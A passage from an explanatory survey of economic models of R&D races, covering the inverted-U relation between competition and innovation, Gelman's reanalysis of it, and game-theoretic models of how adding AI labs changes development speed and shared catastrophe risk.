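Levin and Reiss (1984), in *Tests of a Schumpeterian Model of R&D and Market Structure*, criticize early models of market structure and research because they assume identical firms and almost all ignore spillovers. A spillover gives a firm some benefit from a rival's success, which raises *L*, so the formula above implies that an entrant puts less pressure on incumbents when results leak. Spillovers also raise each firm's hazard rate, so weaker pressure doesn't necessarily mean slower progress.

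The assumption of independent luck also matters. Vickers modelled races in which firms share some of their luck, on a scale from zero, where their chances are independent, to one, where extra firms merely duplicate one another's work. If discounting is ignored, his formula at a value of one third gives each firm a speed of 4.16 with three firms and 4.05 with four, so the incumbents slow down slightly even though they pay for research as they go. The fourth firm makes the field as a whole 18 percent faster, compared with 43 percent when luck is independent.

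The prize in the models of Lee and Wilde and of Reinganum carries no danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI firms whose research creates a risk of disaster for everyone. Even with such a risk, more labs still make each lab race harder in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), as long as the industry's total catastrophe risk at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If every lab adds a risk of its own, each may instead devote less of its computing power to making models more capable.

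Finally, past work doesn't count in these memoryless models, so no firm can be ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that they are therefore not really races. Firms compete at full strength until one succeeds, because none ever falls far enough behind to give up. When past work does count, a new competitor that would make equal rivals push harder may not change the pace of a leader who is far ahead.

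## The view that the effect depends on how close the rivals are

When past work counts, a firm can be ahead of its rivals, level with them or behind them, and tougher competition may affect it differently in each position. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005) presents the best-known model of this kind. In it, tougher competition makes firms that are level innovate more and discourages firms that are behind. Total innovation can therefore rise with competition up to a point and then fall, tracing an upside-down U.

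### Two firms, level or one step apart

Each industry in the model has two firms, and each research success moves a firm up one step in technology, which lowers its production costs by a fixed proportion. The firms are either neck and neck, with equal technology, or one step apart, as leader and laggard. The gap never exceeds one step, because if a leader advanced again, the laggard would automatically learn the leader's old technology. A leader would gain nothing from a second step, so it does no research while ahead.

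The leader earns a profit of π a year and the laggard earns nothing. When the firms are level, their profits depend on how well they avoid a price war. Each earns half of π if they collude fully and nothing if they don't collude at all. The model's measure of competition, *D*, is the share of a leader's profit that a level firm does not earn. It runs from 0.5 under full collusion to 1 under no collusion.

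Running at a speed of *h* costs a firm *h*²/2 a year. A laggard can also copy, which adds *k* to its hazard rate for free. Let *h*₀ be the speed of each level firm and *h*₋₁ the speed a laggard pays for. As in Vickers' rule, each firm adds speed until the last unit costs as much as the next step is worth. Aghion and colleagues set the discount rate to zero to get simple formulas, and their simulations gave the same results with a positive rate. The equilibrium conditions are then:

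*h*₀²/2 + *kh*₀ = *D*π

*h*₋₁²/2 + (*k* + *h*₀)*h*₋₁ = (1 − *D*)π + *h*₀²/2

In the first condition, *D*π is the extra yearly profit a level firm would earn by taking the lead. Tougher competition raises this gain by making it less profitable to be level, so level firms speed up. Economists call this the escape-competition effect. In the second condition, (1 − *D*)π is the profit a laggard can earn by drawing level. Tougher competition shrinks it, and the laggard slows down, which is the Schumpeterian effect. Solving the two conditions gives:

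*h*₀ = √(*k*² + 2*D*π) − *k*

*h*₋₁ = √(*k*² + *h*₀² + 2π) − *k* − *h*₀

An industry alternates between being level and having a leader. Two level firms stay level for 1/(2*h*₀) years on average, until one of them advances. The laggard then needs 1/(*h*₋₁ + *k*) years to catch up. Each full cycle contains two innovations, so total innovation per year is:

*I* = 4*h*₀(*h*₋₁ + *k*) / (2*h*₀ + *h*₋₁ + *k*)

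With a leader's profit of 1 and copying help of 0.4, the formulas give these results:

| Competition *D* | Profit of each level firm | Speed of each level firm | Speed the laggard pays for | Months spent level | Months until the laggard catches up | Innovations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 1.110 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 6.8 | 14.5 | 1.130 |
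| 1 | 0 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 5.6 | 16.0 | 1.109 |

When *D* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the level phase gets 2.1 months shorter and the catch-up phase 1.7 months longer, so the whole cycle gets shorter. When *D* rises from 0.75 to 1, the level phase gets only 1.1 months shorter and the catch-up phase 1.6 months longer, so the cycle gets longer. The innovation rate peaks at 1.131 a year, when *D* is about 0.70.

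Tougher competition also reduces the share of industries that are level at any time. In the example, the share falls from 41 percent at the lowest *D* to 26 percent at the highest. More industries are then in the state where tougher competition slows research instead of speeding it up.

The curve in this example is almost flat, with a peak only 2 percent above the ends. Half of the innovations are laggards catching up, which doesn't advance the industry's best technology. The best technology advances once per cycle, or every 21.2 to 21.7 months depending on *D*, so the difference between the best and worst levels of competition is about two weeks per advance.

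### Copying and the starting position

The amount of copying help determines whether innovation peaks at an intermediate level of competition. With no copying help and a leader's profit of 1, raising *D* from 0.5 to 1 lowers total innovation by 9 percent, and every increase in competition reduces it. With copying help of 1, the same change raises innovation by 25 percent, and every increase helps. Innovation rises and then falls only when copying help is between about 0.2 and 0.66. Easy copying keeps firms level more of the time, so the escape-competition effect operates more often. In the model, tougher competition is therefore more likely to speed up research if AI methods leak quickly between labs.

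The formula for total innovation averages over many industries or a very long time. Frontier AI is one industry, and its current state matters more than the average. Suppose *D* rises from 0.75 to 1 in the two-firm example. If the firms are level today, the expected wait for the next advance in the best technology falls from 6.8 months to 5.6. If one firm is already ahead, the laggard has to catch up before either firm can advance the best technology, and the expected wait rises from 21.2 months to 21.7.

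The second result depends heavily on the assumption that the leader does no research. Gilbert, in a survey quoted in Delbono and Lambertini's *Innovation and product market concentration* (2022), also questions why a laggard could not leapfrog the best current technology. An AI lab that expected to keep the advantage of a second step would continue its research while ahead, so the best technology would keep improving before a rival caught up.

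### Patents in British industry

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. Their sample of 311 firms in 17 industries included every firm with a name beginning with A to L and all firms with large research budgets, except those with missing data or big mergers. They measured innovation by the average number of US patents per firm in each industry and year, weighting each patent by how often other patents cited it. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average profit margin after the cost of capital, so thinner margins meant more competition.

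With controls for permanent differences between industries and for shocks common to each year, patents first rose and then fell as margins got thinner. The estimated peak is at a margin of about 5 percent of sales, close to the sample median. At a margin one standard deviation from the peak, about 3 or 7.6 percent, the predicted number of patents is about 10 percent lower.

Innovation may also affect competition, since a successful innovator may drive rivals out. To account for this, the authors used changes in competition that came from government policy, including the Thatcher privatizations, the European Single Market and the interventions of the British merger authority. The curve barely changed. When they replaced patents with research spending, the shape was the same, but the sample was much smaller and the estimates were not statistically significant.

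Their model makes two further predictions, and the data supported both. Industries with more competition had wider productivity gaps between the best firm and the rest, and the upside-down U was steeper in industries where firms were closer in productivity. These findings are better evidence for the mechanism than the curve alone, because other mechanisms can produce the same curve. *Reconciling the Original Schumpeterian Model with the Observed Inverted-U Relationship* (2018) derives the curve from credit rationing. When competition is low and innovation is very profitable, people without talent try to pass as innovators, and lenders ration credit to everyone. Some competition discourages these imitators, so talented innovators can borrow more easily.

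### Later tests of the curve

The statistician Andrew Gelman doubted the curve when he first saw the published graph. He argued in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025) that the dots seem to rise and then flatten, without falling. The authors had fitted a quadratic, which has to turn down somewhere, but a more flexible curve they drew also turned down.

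In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), Gelman applied other methods to the original data. The original Poisson regression assumes that patent counts vary much less than they do. When he corrected for this without adjusting for industry, the uncertainty about the curve's bend roughly tripled, and the bend was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The bend was clear again once he adjusted for industry.

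Gelman then fitted two straight lines joined by a smooth corner, which let the right-hand side rise, stay flat or fall. It fell in all 4,000 of his simulated fits. He concluded that the inverted U is a real pattern in these data, but only if the curve has the same shape in every industry. If each industry had its own curve, he wrote, there would be no way to find the pattern, because the data are too sparse to estimate the curves reliably. Aghion and colleagues fitted the four most innovative industries one at a time and reported "part or all of an inverted-U shape" in each. That is weak support, since a line that only rises or only falls also counts as part of an inverted U.

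Gelman also doubts that changes in patents within an industry measure changes in innovation. Electric and gas companies had no patents in the first years of the data and then suddenly had many. He thinks the downward part of the curve reflects how patents are counted in only a couple of industries.

Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, studied listed US manufacturing firms and found that innovation falls slightly as competition increases. He used exchange rates to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. To explain why this differs from the British result, he modified the model to assume that British industries are more neck and neck than American ones. He found support for this in the data, but warned that differences between the samples could also be responsible.

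Hashmi's 2011 draft had reported the opposite, finding that more competition goes with more innovation in a sample of 7,789 US firms, using other measures of foreign competition. The draft explained this by assuming that American industries are the more neck and neck, but Hashmi described the support for that assumption as not strong, and the average technology gap was 0.49 in both countries. The modified model can therefore fit either a positive or a negative relationship. It predicts an industry's response only if someone first measures how close the firms are, and the two versions of the paper differ on which country's firms were closer.

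### Tougher competition and more competitors

Aghion and colleagues model two firms and vary how hard they compete, but no firm enters or leaves. The model therefore can't show how adding a firm would change research speed, and the claim that "a moderate number of AI labs is best for speed" does not follow from it. The British data have the same limitation because they measure competition by profit margins, which can be low with three sellers or high with ten.

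A new AI lab could affect *D* indirectly. If its arrival starts a price war between level incumbents, they earn less by staying level and have more reason to pull ahead. But the step-by-step model leaves out the entrant's own research and the share of the market it would take from whoever wins. Gilbert, Riis and Riis (2018), in *Stepwise innovation by an oligopoly*, extended the model to more than two firms and found that its predictions about competition do not carry over.

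The effect of more firms on research depends on how the market divides profits among them. Marshall and Parra (2019), in *Innovation and Competition*, study firms that compete both in selling and in research. They find that reducing competition can raise research spending in some markets and lower it in others, depending on how the number of sellers affects profits before and after an innovation. Vives similarly finds that extra firms and closer substitutes have opposite effects on research effort.

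Delbono and Lambertini put such a market into Lee and Wilde's race. While they race, the firms all sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The first to succeed cuts its production cost by *d*, but the losers stay in business. If *s* is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the original production cost, the yearly profits with *n* firms are:

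- before anyone succeeds: *s*²/(*n* + 1)²
- for the winner: (*s* + *nd*)²/(*n* + 1)²
- for each loser: (*s* − *d*)²/(*n* + 1)²

Unlike Lee and Wilde's fixed prize, the difference between winning and losing shrinks when a firm joins, because more sellers share the market.

Delbono and Lambertini's example of an upside-down U assumes *s* = 1, a small cost reduction of 0.01 and highly productive research. Their first-order condition gives the figures below. The speeds are based on a discount rate of 10 percent.

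| Firms | Winner's yearly profit minus a loser's | Speed of each | Total speed | Total research spending a year | Offset of the newest firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.004 | – |
| 2 | 0.0067 | 2.23 | 4.47 | 0.100 | −72% |
| 3 | 0.0051 | 2.02 | 6.05 | 0.122 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.0041 | 1.74 | 6.95 | 0.121 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.0034 | 1.51 | 7.55 | 0.114 | 61% |

Total spending peaks at three firms, but total research speed keeps rising through at least twenty because each firm gets diminishing returns on its spending. Someone who tracked only research budgets would wrongly conclude that the fourth firm had slowed the field.

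When a third or later firm enters, incumbents slow their research even though they pay for it as they go. The fourth firm's offset is 48 percent, compared with minus 20 percent in the earlier example with pay-as-you-go spending and a fixed prize. The fourth firm's entry cuts the difference in payoff between winning and losing by about a fifth, which outweighs the extra pressure to finish first.

The result depends heavily on the size of the improvement. If the winner instead cuts its cost by 0.5, it takes most of the market, and total spending rises with every entrant. A fourth firm then reduces the difference between winning and losing by only 7 percent, and the incumbents hardly change their research speed, so the offset is about zero. For AI, this suggests that an extra lab would replace more of its rivals' work in a race for a small improvement to existing products than in a race for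 a system that could take over the market.

Delbono and Lambertini also report that total spending falls with every added firm when research is unproductive or firms are very impatient, but this result comes from an algebra mistake. Their equation for the square root of spending has one positive and one negative solution, and their rule picks the negative one whenever it is larger in absolute value. In their example, a monopolist would spend 0.46 a year to raise its profit by 0.01 a year. With the positive solution, total spending rises until there are three firms and then falls, which is another upside-down U.

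Some studies count competitors. Delbono and Lambertini describe a study by Peneder and Woerter of Swiss firms from 1999 to 2008, which found that research spending rises and then falls as the number of rivals grows. They also describe a study of 3,138 Italian firms by Bontempi and colleagues, which found an upside-down U in computers, pharmaceuticals and shipbuilding but other shapes in other industries. Both studies concern spending, which in the example above peaks well before speed does as competitors are added.

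### Races with several stages

A model of a race with several stages can allow a firm to fall behind without limiting the race to two firms or requiring the leader to stop. Christopher Harris and John Vickers analyzed such races in 1987, as did Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro. Firms must complete a series of steps, and only the first to finish wins the prize. In both analyses the leader works harder than the follower, and both firms work harder as the gap between them closes.

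The earlier race with running spending, a prize of 10 and a discount rate of 0.1 can show why if we divide it into steps and a speed of *h* on any step costs *h*² a year. Two labs that are both one step from the prize each run at a speed of 3.37. If one of them needs two steps, the leader runs at 2.01 and the laggard at 1.26. The laggard works less because its next success would only bring it level, and the leader works less because it is in less danger of losing.

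Adding a third lab to two that are one step from the prize gives these results:

| Position of the entrant | Speed of each incumbent | Speed of the entrant | Average wait for the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 3.37 | – | 54 days |
| Two steps behind | 3.37 | 0.06 | 54 days |
| One step behind | 3.46 | 0.93 | 50 days |
| Level | 4.01 | 4.01 | 30 days |

An entrant two steps behind has almost no effect. It would have to complete two steps before either leader completed one, so it barely tries, and the leaders can ignore it. An entrant level with the leaders shortens the wait by 24 days, six times as much as one a step behind. In this example, an entrant's position therefore matters more than whether incumbents would speed up or slow down against an equal rival.

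The effect is even larger when a single lab leads. Suppose one lab is a step from the prize and its only rival is a step behind it. The average wait is 133 days. If a newcomer arrives level with the leader, the leader speeds up from 2.01 to 3.46 and the average wait drops to 50 days. If the newcomer arrived level with the laggard instead, the leader would still have no equal rival.

The University of Michigan's *Innovation gets a boost with the right competition* describes research by Yue Maggie Zhou and Xiaoyang Li on listed US manufacturers. Firms facing more import competition from high-wage countries raised their research spending and produced more patents, including more valuable ones. This loosely fits the view that the effect depends on how close the rivals are, since producers in high-wage countries are probably closer to American firms in technology. But they may also sell closer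 substitutes, so the study does not isolate the effect of technological distance.

Two features of AI could make distance a poorer guide than it is in the example. An entrant may get through the early steps with little effort by copying published or leaked methods, so a lab that is a year behind may be able to catch up in a few months. Incumbents also have to guess how far behind a secretive rival is. If they think an entrant two steps behind is level with them, they speed up as if it were, and the date moves earlier even though the entrant itself contributes almost nothing.

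## The view that a shared danger changes the answer in AI

In the races described so far, the worst outcome for a firm is that a rival wins. AI could also cause a catastrophe that would ruin the winner along with everyone else, such as people losing control of a very capable system. A lab that goes faster keeps the commercial gain but shares the added danger with all its rivals.

A shared danger gives every lab a reason to slow down that no firm in Loury's or Lee and Wilde's race has. But a lab that slows down alone removes only part of the danger and may lose the prize. Models of AI races differ on which of these matters more and on how an extra lab changes the balance.

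### Giving up safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that choose only how careful to be. Each of *n* teams is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and μ, then picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. With probability *s* its AI works, and the winner gets 1 while each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and every team gets 0. When μ is small, a team can overtake most rivals by cutting safety.

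Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes a catastrophe more likely, but only if this team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when:

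*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose full safety. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to be the one whose shortcuts cause the catastrophe.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these catastrophe risks:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability, μ = 1 | Each knows its own, μ = 1 | All know everyone's, μ = 1 | Each knows its own, μ = 6 | All know everyone's, μ = 6 |
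|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 0.9% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% | 0.6% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

When everyone's capability is public, the leader gives up just enough safety to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it. With more teams, its lead tends to be smaller, so it gives up more safety and the risk rises. When teams know only their own capability and μ is large, only weak teams cut safety. A weak team is less likely to win against many rivals, so an extra team lowers the risk.

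The model includes no research budgets or dates, so it cannot show how much sooner an extra team brings the first success. It does suggest how a field could speed up without spending more. If the winning score measures speed, a fourth team raises it because the best of four teams is usually more capable than the best of three, and often also because every team takes fewer precautions.

The danger of an extra team depends on how much teams mind losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge that the winner will donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose three teams know everyone's capability, μ is 1, and all three pledge half. If they consider a donation 40 percent as bad as a catastrophe, their effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 53 to 38 percent. Adding a fourth team that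 also signs raises the risk to 46 percent, which is still below the 53 percent for three teams without the pledge.

### A fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. The industry's total resources are fixed, so a new firm leaves less for each of the others. Every firm then puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the field moves faster and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives rises.

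An entrant that brings no new resources can still speed up the field. Suppose an industry has 12 units of resources, and research speed is proportional to what firms spend on it. Three firms have 4 units each and spend half on speed and half on safety, so total spending on speed is 6. When a fourth firm joins, each has 3 units. If each now spends 60 percent on speed, that is 1.8 each and 7.2 in total. The three incumbents have each slowed down, offsetting 33 percent of the entrant's spending on speed, but the field is still a fifth faster. The extra spending on speed comes from safety spending, which falls from 6 to 4.8.

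When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race even though AGI has a negative expected value for each. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a catastrophe costs each firm 50, whether or not it took part in the race. With three equal firms and a catastrophe risk of 36 percent, AGI is worth 0.64 × 33.3 − 0.36 × 50 = 3.3 to each. If a fourth firm raises the risk to 40 percent, the value falls to 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5. All four would now prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that left the other three to race would still face a 36 percent chance of losing 50, with no chance of winning the prize. Its expected loss would rise from 5 to 18, so it stays in the race.

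Dziuda gives much the same explanation of the result in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. The article suggests this is why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds all firms would let each slow down without falling behind.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the money on safety, but above the critical number of firms it raises the risk of catastrophe. An extra competitor can help if it behaves differently from the others. According to UChicago Harris, a government project built for safety could lead private firms to be more cautious. The effect of one more lab therefore depends partly on whether its rivals believe it will be careful.

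Tan finds a similar trap in *The Suicide Region* with only two players, the United States and China. In the model, a catastrophe hurts both equally, whichever caused it, so the loss cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Each may then deploy AGI early even when the expected value is negative. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another version of the paper, points to major labs that closed their safety teams as evidence that the players are minimizing safety costs. The closures fit the model, but labs also reorganize for other reasons. The loss doesn't cancel if a player can make the catastrophe less likely by slowing down, which is a case Gan's model covers.

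### Gan's race

Gan's unrefereed paper models labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Unlike in the earlier models, luck doesn't affect a lab's pace, so the share it uses to improve its models is the only thing that determines when it finishes.

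A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. If none happens, every lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one also wins the prize *V* for commercial leadership. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a given rival by e^κ. In Gan's calibration, e^κ is about 1.08, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

Slowing down makes the takeoff safer because safety research continues in the meantime. In the calibration, a year of that research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64 percent. Delay also adds months of exposure to models that are already dangerous, but with Gan's numbers the research lowers the risk by more than the extra exposure raises it.

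For a lab level with its rivals, arriving a month earlier raises its expected payoff, before counting the added danger, by the proportion

*g* = *r* + κ · (*n* − 1)/*n* · *V*/(*V* + *nB*)

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, and the rest is the value of better odds of winning the prize. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent and the prize at three times *B*. A month is then worth 2.50 percent with two labs, 2.75 with three, 2.66 with four and 2.50 with five, so adding rivals hardly changes what a lab gains by hurrying.

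The main version of the model assumes that the number of labs doesn't affect the total catastrophe risk at a given pace. Each of *n* labs causes one *n*th of the danger, so a lab that slows down alone removes only one *n*th of the danger that the whole field would remove by slowing together. A lab will therefore accept a month's delay only if the same delay by the whole field would cut cumulative catastrophe risk by at least *n* × *g*, a minimum that Gan calls the hurdle. (Cumulative risk is the sum of the monthly rates. A sum of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.) The benefit of a further month's delay is larger when labs are racing faster, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

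| Labs | Hurdle per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A third lab shortens the takeoff period by almost ten months, and a fourth by three and a half. A fifth changes nothing, because labs already spend everything they can on research. The fourth lab has a small effect even though research nearly doubles, because a lab has to quadruple its research computing power to double its pace.

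In this model, the labs' speeds do not add up to a total, so the offset cannot be calculated. A newcomer that works at the same pace as its rivals reaches the end when they do, so the whole speed-up comes from incumbents working faster. In the example based on Lee and Wilde's model, by contrast, most of the gain from a fourth firm came from the newcomer's own work.

If the labs in Gan's model agreed on a single pace, the hurdle would fall to the discount rate of 0.25 percent, and the takeoff period would take 69 months, with a 6 percent catastrophe risk. The result would be nearly the same if labs chose separately but speed did not affect who won the prize, with three labs taking 55 months. With a danger this large, fear of catastrophe would almost stop the race if going faster gave labs no advantage over rivals.

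### When each lab adds its own risk

The gain from hurrying falls slightly, from 2.75 to 2.66 percent, when the number of labs rises from three to four. The hurdle rises only because the model multiplies that gain by four instead of three. The race therefore speeds up only under the assumption that a fourth lab makes each of the other three less dangerous.

Gan also solves a version in which each lab adds a fixed risk equal to one third of the total in the three-lab race. The multiplier then stays at three, and the pressure from the contest for the prize peaks at three labs. The hurdles below come from Gan's formula. The other figures are approximate because they are interpolated from results that Gan reports for other cases.

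| Labs | Hurdle per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 34% | 20 months | 55% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 43% | 19 months | 83% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 34% | 20 months | 87% |

In the version with a shared danger, a third lab speeds up the race by about two months instead of almost ten, and a fourth or fifth slows it slightly. With more rivals, a month's lead adds fewer percentage points to a lab's chance of winning. The prize also becomes a smaller part of each lab's expected payoff, while the business it would lose in a catastrophe stays the same size.

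Total catastrophe risk still rises with each additional lab, so someone worried mainly about catastrophe would oppose a fourth lab under either assumption, even though the race slows a little under one of them.

Gan uses the first version to isolate how labs react to each other, and doesn't present it as an estimate of how an added lab changes the danger. The second version seems more realistic for an entrant with its own chips and models. If the main danger is that some lab loses control of its models, one more lab does not make the others' models safer. The first version fits better if the entrant takes over some of the other labs' work.

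### What Gan assumes

The model's inputs largely determine its results for three labs. The 18 months, the 75 percent catastrophe risk and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The discount rate, the size of the prize, the growth of computing power and the returns to research are also assumptions. The model's own predictions are the changes in pace when a lab is added or removed.

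Those predictions depend on how dangerous AI is. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, labs accept a month's delay for a benefit of 1.7 percent instead of 8.3 percent. If the risk is below about 11.8 percent, three labs would not choose to spend half their computing power on research at any value of κ, because they would go faster even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give a median chance of catastrophe of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

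The length of the takeoff also matters. If it takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ fits either. With κ at its original value, Gan finds that labs spend 95 percent on research in a 9- or 12-month takeoff and 33 percent in a 36-month one. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so an extra month adds more exposure to dangerous models, while the benefit of the extra safety research hardly changes. The danger therefore restrains labs less.

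Armstrong's teams can change only their safety and Gan's labs only their research, but a real lab can change both. Gan tests part of this by requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent. Three labs then raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which by Gan's timing formula cuts the takeoff period from 18 months to about 16. The catastrophe risk falls to 54 percent, but it would fall to about 4 percent if all labs kept to a single pace. Safer technology weakens the reason to go slowly, so labs lose some of the safety gain by going faster.

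### When the danger can stop a race

The labs in Gan's model choose one pace and keep to it. If firms can watch each other and react, a shared danger may end the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they decide to stop permanently. More advanced technology earns a firm more but raises the risk of a catastrophe at any given moment. Once both have stopped, the danger ends, and they keep earning from what they have built.

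A firm gains by continuing as long as its profit grows by a larger percentage than the catastrophe risk it adds. Suppose two firms reach the point where the percentage gain in profit equals the added risk. If one stops, the other sees this and has no reason to go on alone, so it stops too. Each firm knows this, so neither goes past that point. The race still goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

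The proof requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops. If firms learn this slowly enough, both may race forever, which makes a catastrophe certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is a reckless type that never stops. Faster detection can also backfire when trust is only moderate, because each firm may prefer to wait until its rival has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh note that the upper limit on the race holds for any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it. Their leading example divides revenue with a formula like the one Gan uses for the prize. If that formula is extended to *n* level firms, the race must stop when the monthly catastrophe risk reaches κ(*n* − 1)/*n*. With Gan's κ, that is 3.75 percent for two firms, 5 percent for three and 5.6 percent for four. A third firm can therefore let the race continue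 to a higher level of risk, but it cannot make the race faster, because every firm moves at the same fixed speed until it stops.

The same two economists let firms choose their speed in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and a catastrophe can happen only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm can pause and start again. If both firms race, their profits grow at rate *m*; if both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only *gm*, but there is no risk of catastrophe. Keeping pace is better for both when racing carries a catastrophe risk above (1 − *g*)*m*. For example, if racing would increase profits by 4 percent a month and safety research moves at half of top speed, keeping pace is better when the risk from racing is above 2 percent a month.

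If the risk of catastrophe is below a first cutoff, firms that start out even will race. Above it, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Perpetual racing disappears only if the risk passes a second, higher cutoff. A firm can then pause alone, because its rival also has a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe. Faster safety research and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain, but firms may still race even when safety research nearly matches their top speed.

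Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. AI labs often use their strongest systems internally before releasing them. If a rival sees a firm's progress only at release, the firm can build a lead before the rival reacts, and the longer the lag, the more the firm gains by cheating.

The model has only two firms, so it cannot show how a third would change these cutoffs. A third firm might make pacing harder by giving the others another lab to watch, or easier if it convinces them that a race would be more dangerous.

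The philosopher Toby Ord argues in his unpublished article *AI races* that companies are unlikely to end up in a race to the bottom on safety. According to the article's AI-written abstract, all the labs would prefer other arrangements to a race with very little safety, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or agreeing to publish their safety research.

Armstrong's model can illustrate the lottery. With three teams that know nobody's capability, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, each team expects a payoff of 0.44 from racing. If they drew lots and the winner built the AI alone with full safety, each would expect 0.67 before the draw. But a loser that raced the winner anyway could expect 0.75 instead of 0.5 for staying out, so the labs would need a way to enforce the result. If both losers raced, each team would again expect 0.44. The abstract refers to "the other lab", which suggests a race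 between two. With more labs, more of them would have to accept the result of a draw.

### When one lab slows down or leaves

Gan also asks how rivals respond when one lab restrains itself. If all the labs start level, none has reached its limit on research, and one slows down a little, the others slow down too only if

*V*/*B* > *n*(*n* − 2)

When a lab slows down, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to go slower. But if each had less than an even chance of winning, a further lead improves its chances by more than before, which is a reason to go faster. When the prize is large, the reason to go slower is stronger.

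If one of two labs slows down slightly, the other always slows down too, because the right-hand side is zero. With three labs, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times the business each lab keeps whoever wins. Gan sets it at exactly three times, so a small slowdown by one lab leaves the others' pace unchanged. The prize would have to be more than eight times that business with four labs, and more than fifteen times with five. With four labs and Gan's prize, a small slowdown by one would therefore make the others speed up if they could. In the main version of the model they cannot, because they already use 95 percent of their computing power for research, but they can in the version where each lab adds its own risk.

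Among three labs, a large slowdown by one lab affects its rivals more than a small one. If one lab cuts its research share from 50 percent to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs to 35 percent. The catastrophe risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three did the same. By Gan's timing formula, the two remaining labs take about 20 months instead of 18.

This is much less than the almost ten months by which a third lab shortens the race in the main version of the model, so a lab that stops does not fully undo the effect of its entry. The difference comes mostly from how the model assigns the danger. It assigns half to each of two labs before a third enters, and a third to each afterward. When one of the three stops, it still assigns only a third to each of the other two. If every lab instead adds a fixed risk of its own, the results nearly match, because the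 takeoff without the third lab takes about 20 months in either case.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic about restraint. As UChicago Harris describes their result, if one lab convincingly commits to going slower and investing more in safety, its rivals should slow down too. Gan finds the same for two labs or a very large prize, but not for a small slowdown when four labs compete for a moderate prize. Gan gives each lab a fixed supply of computing power, so rivals cannot take over the chips, researchers or customers of a lab that leaves. If they could, they might finish sooner than Gan's figures suggest.

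## Whether an entrant adds chips, researchers, money and ideas or takes them from rivals

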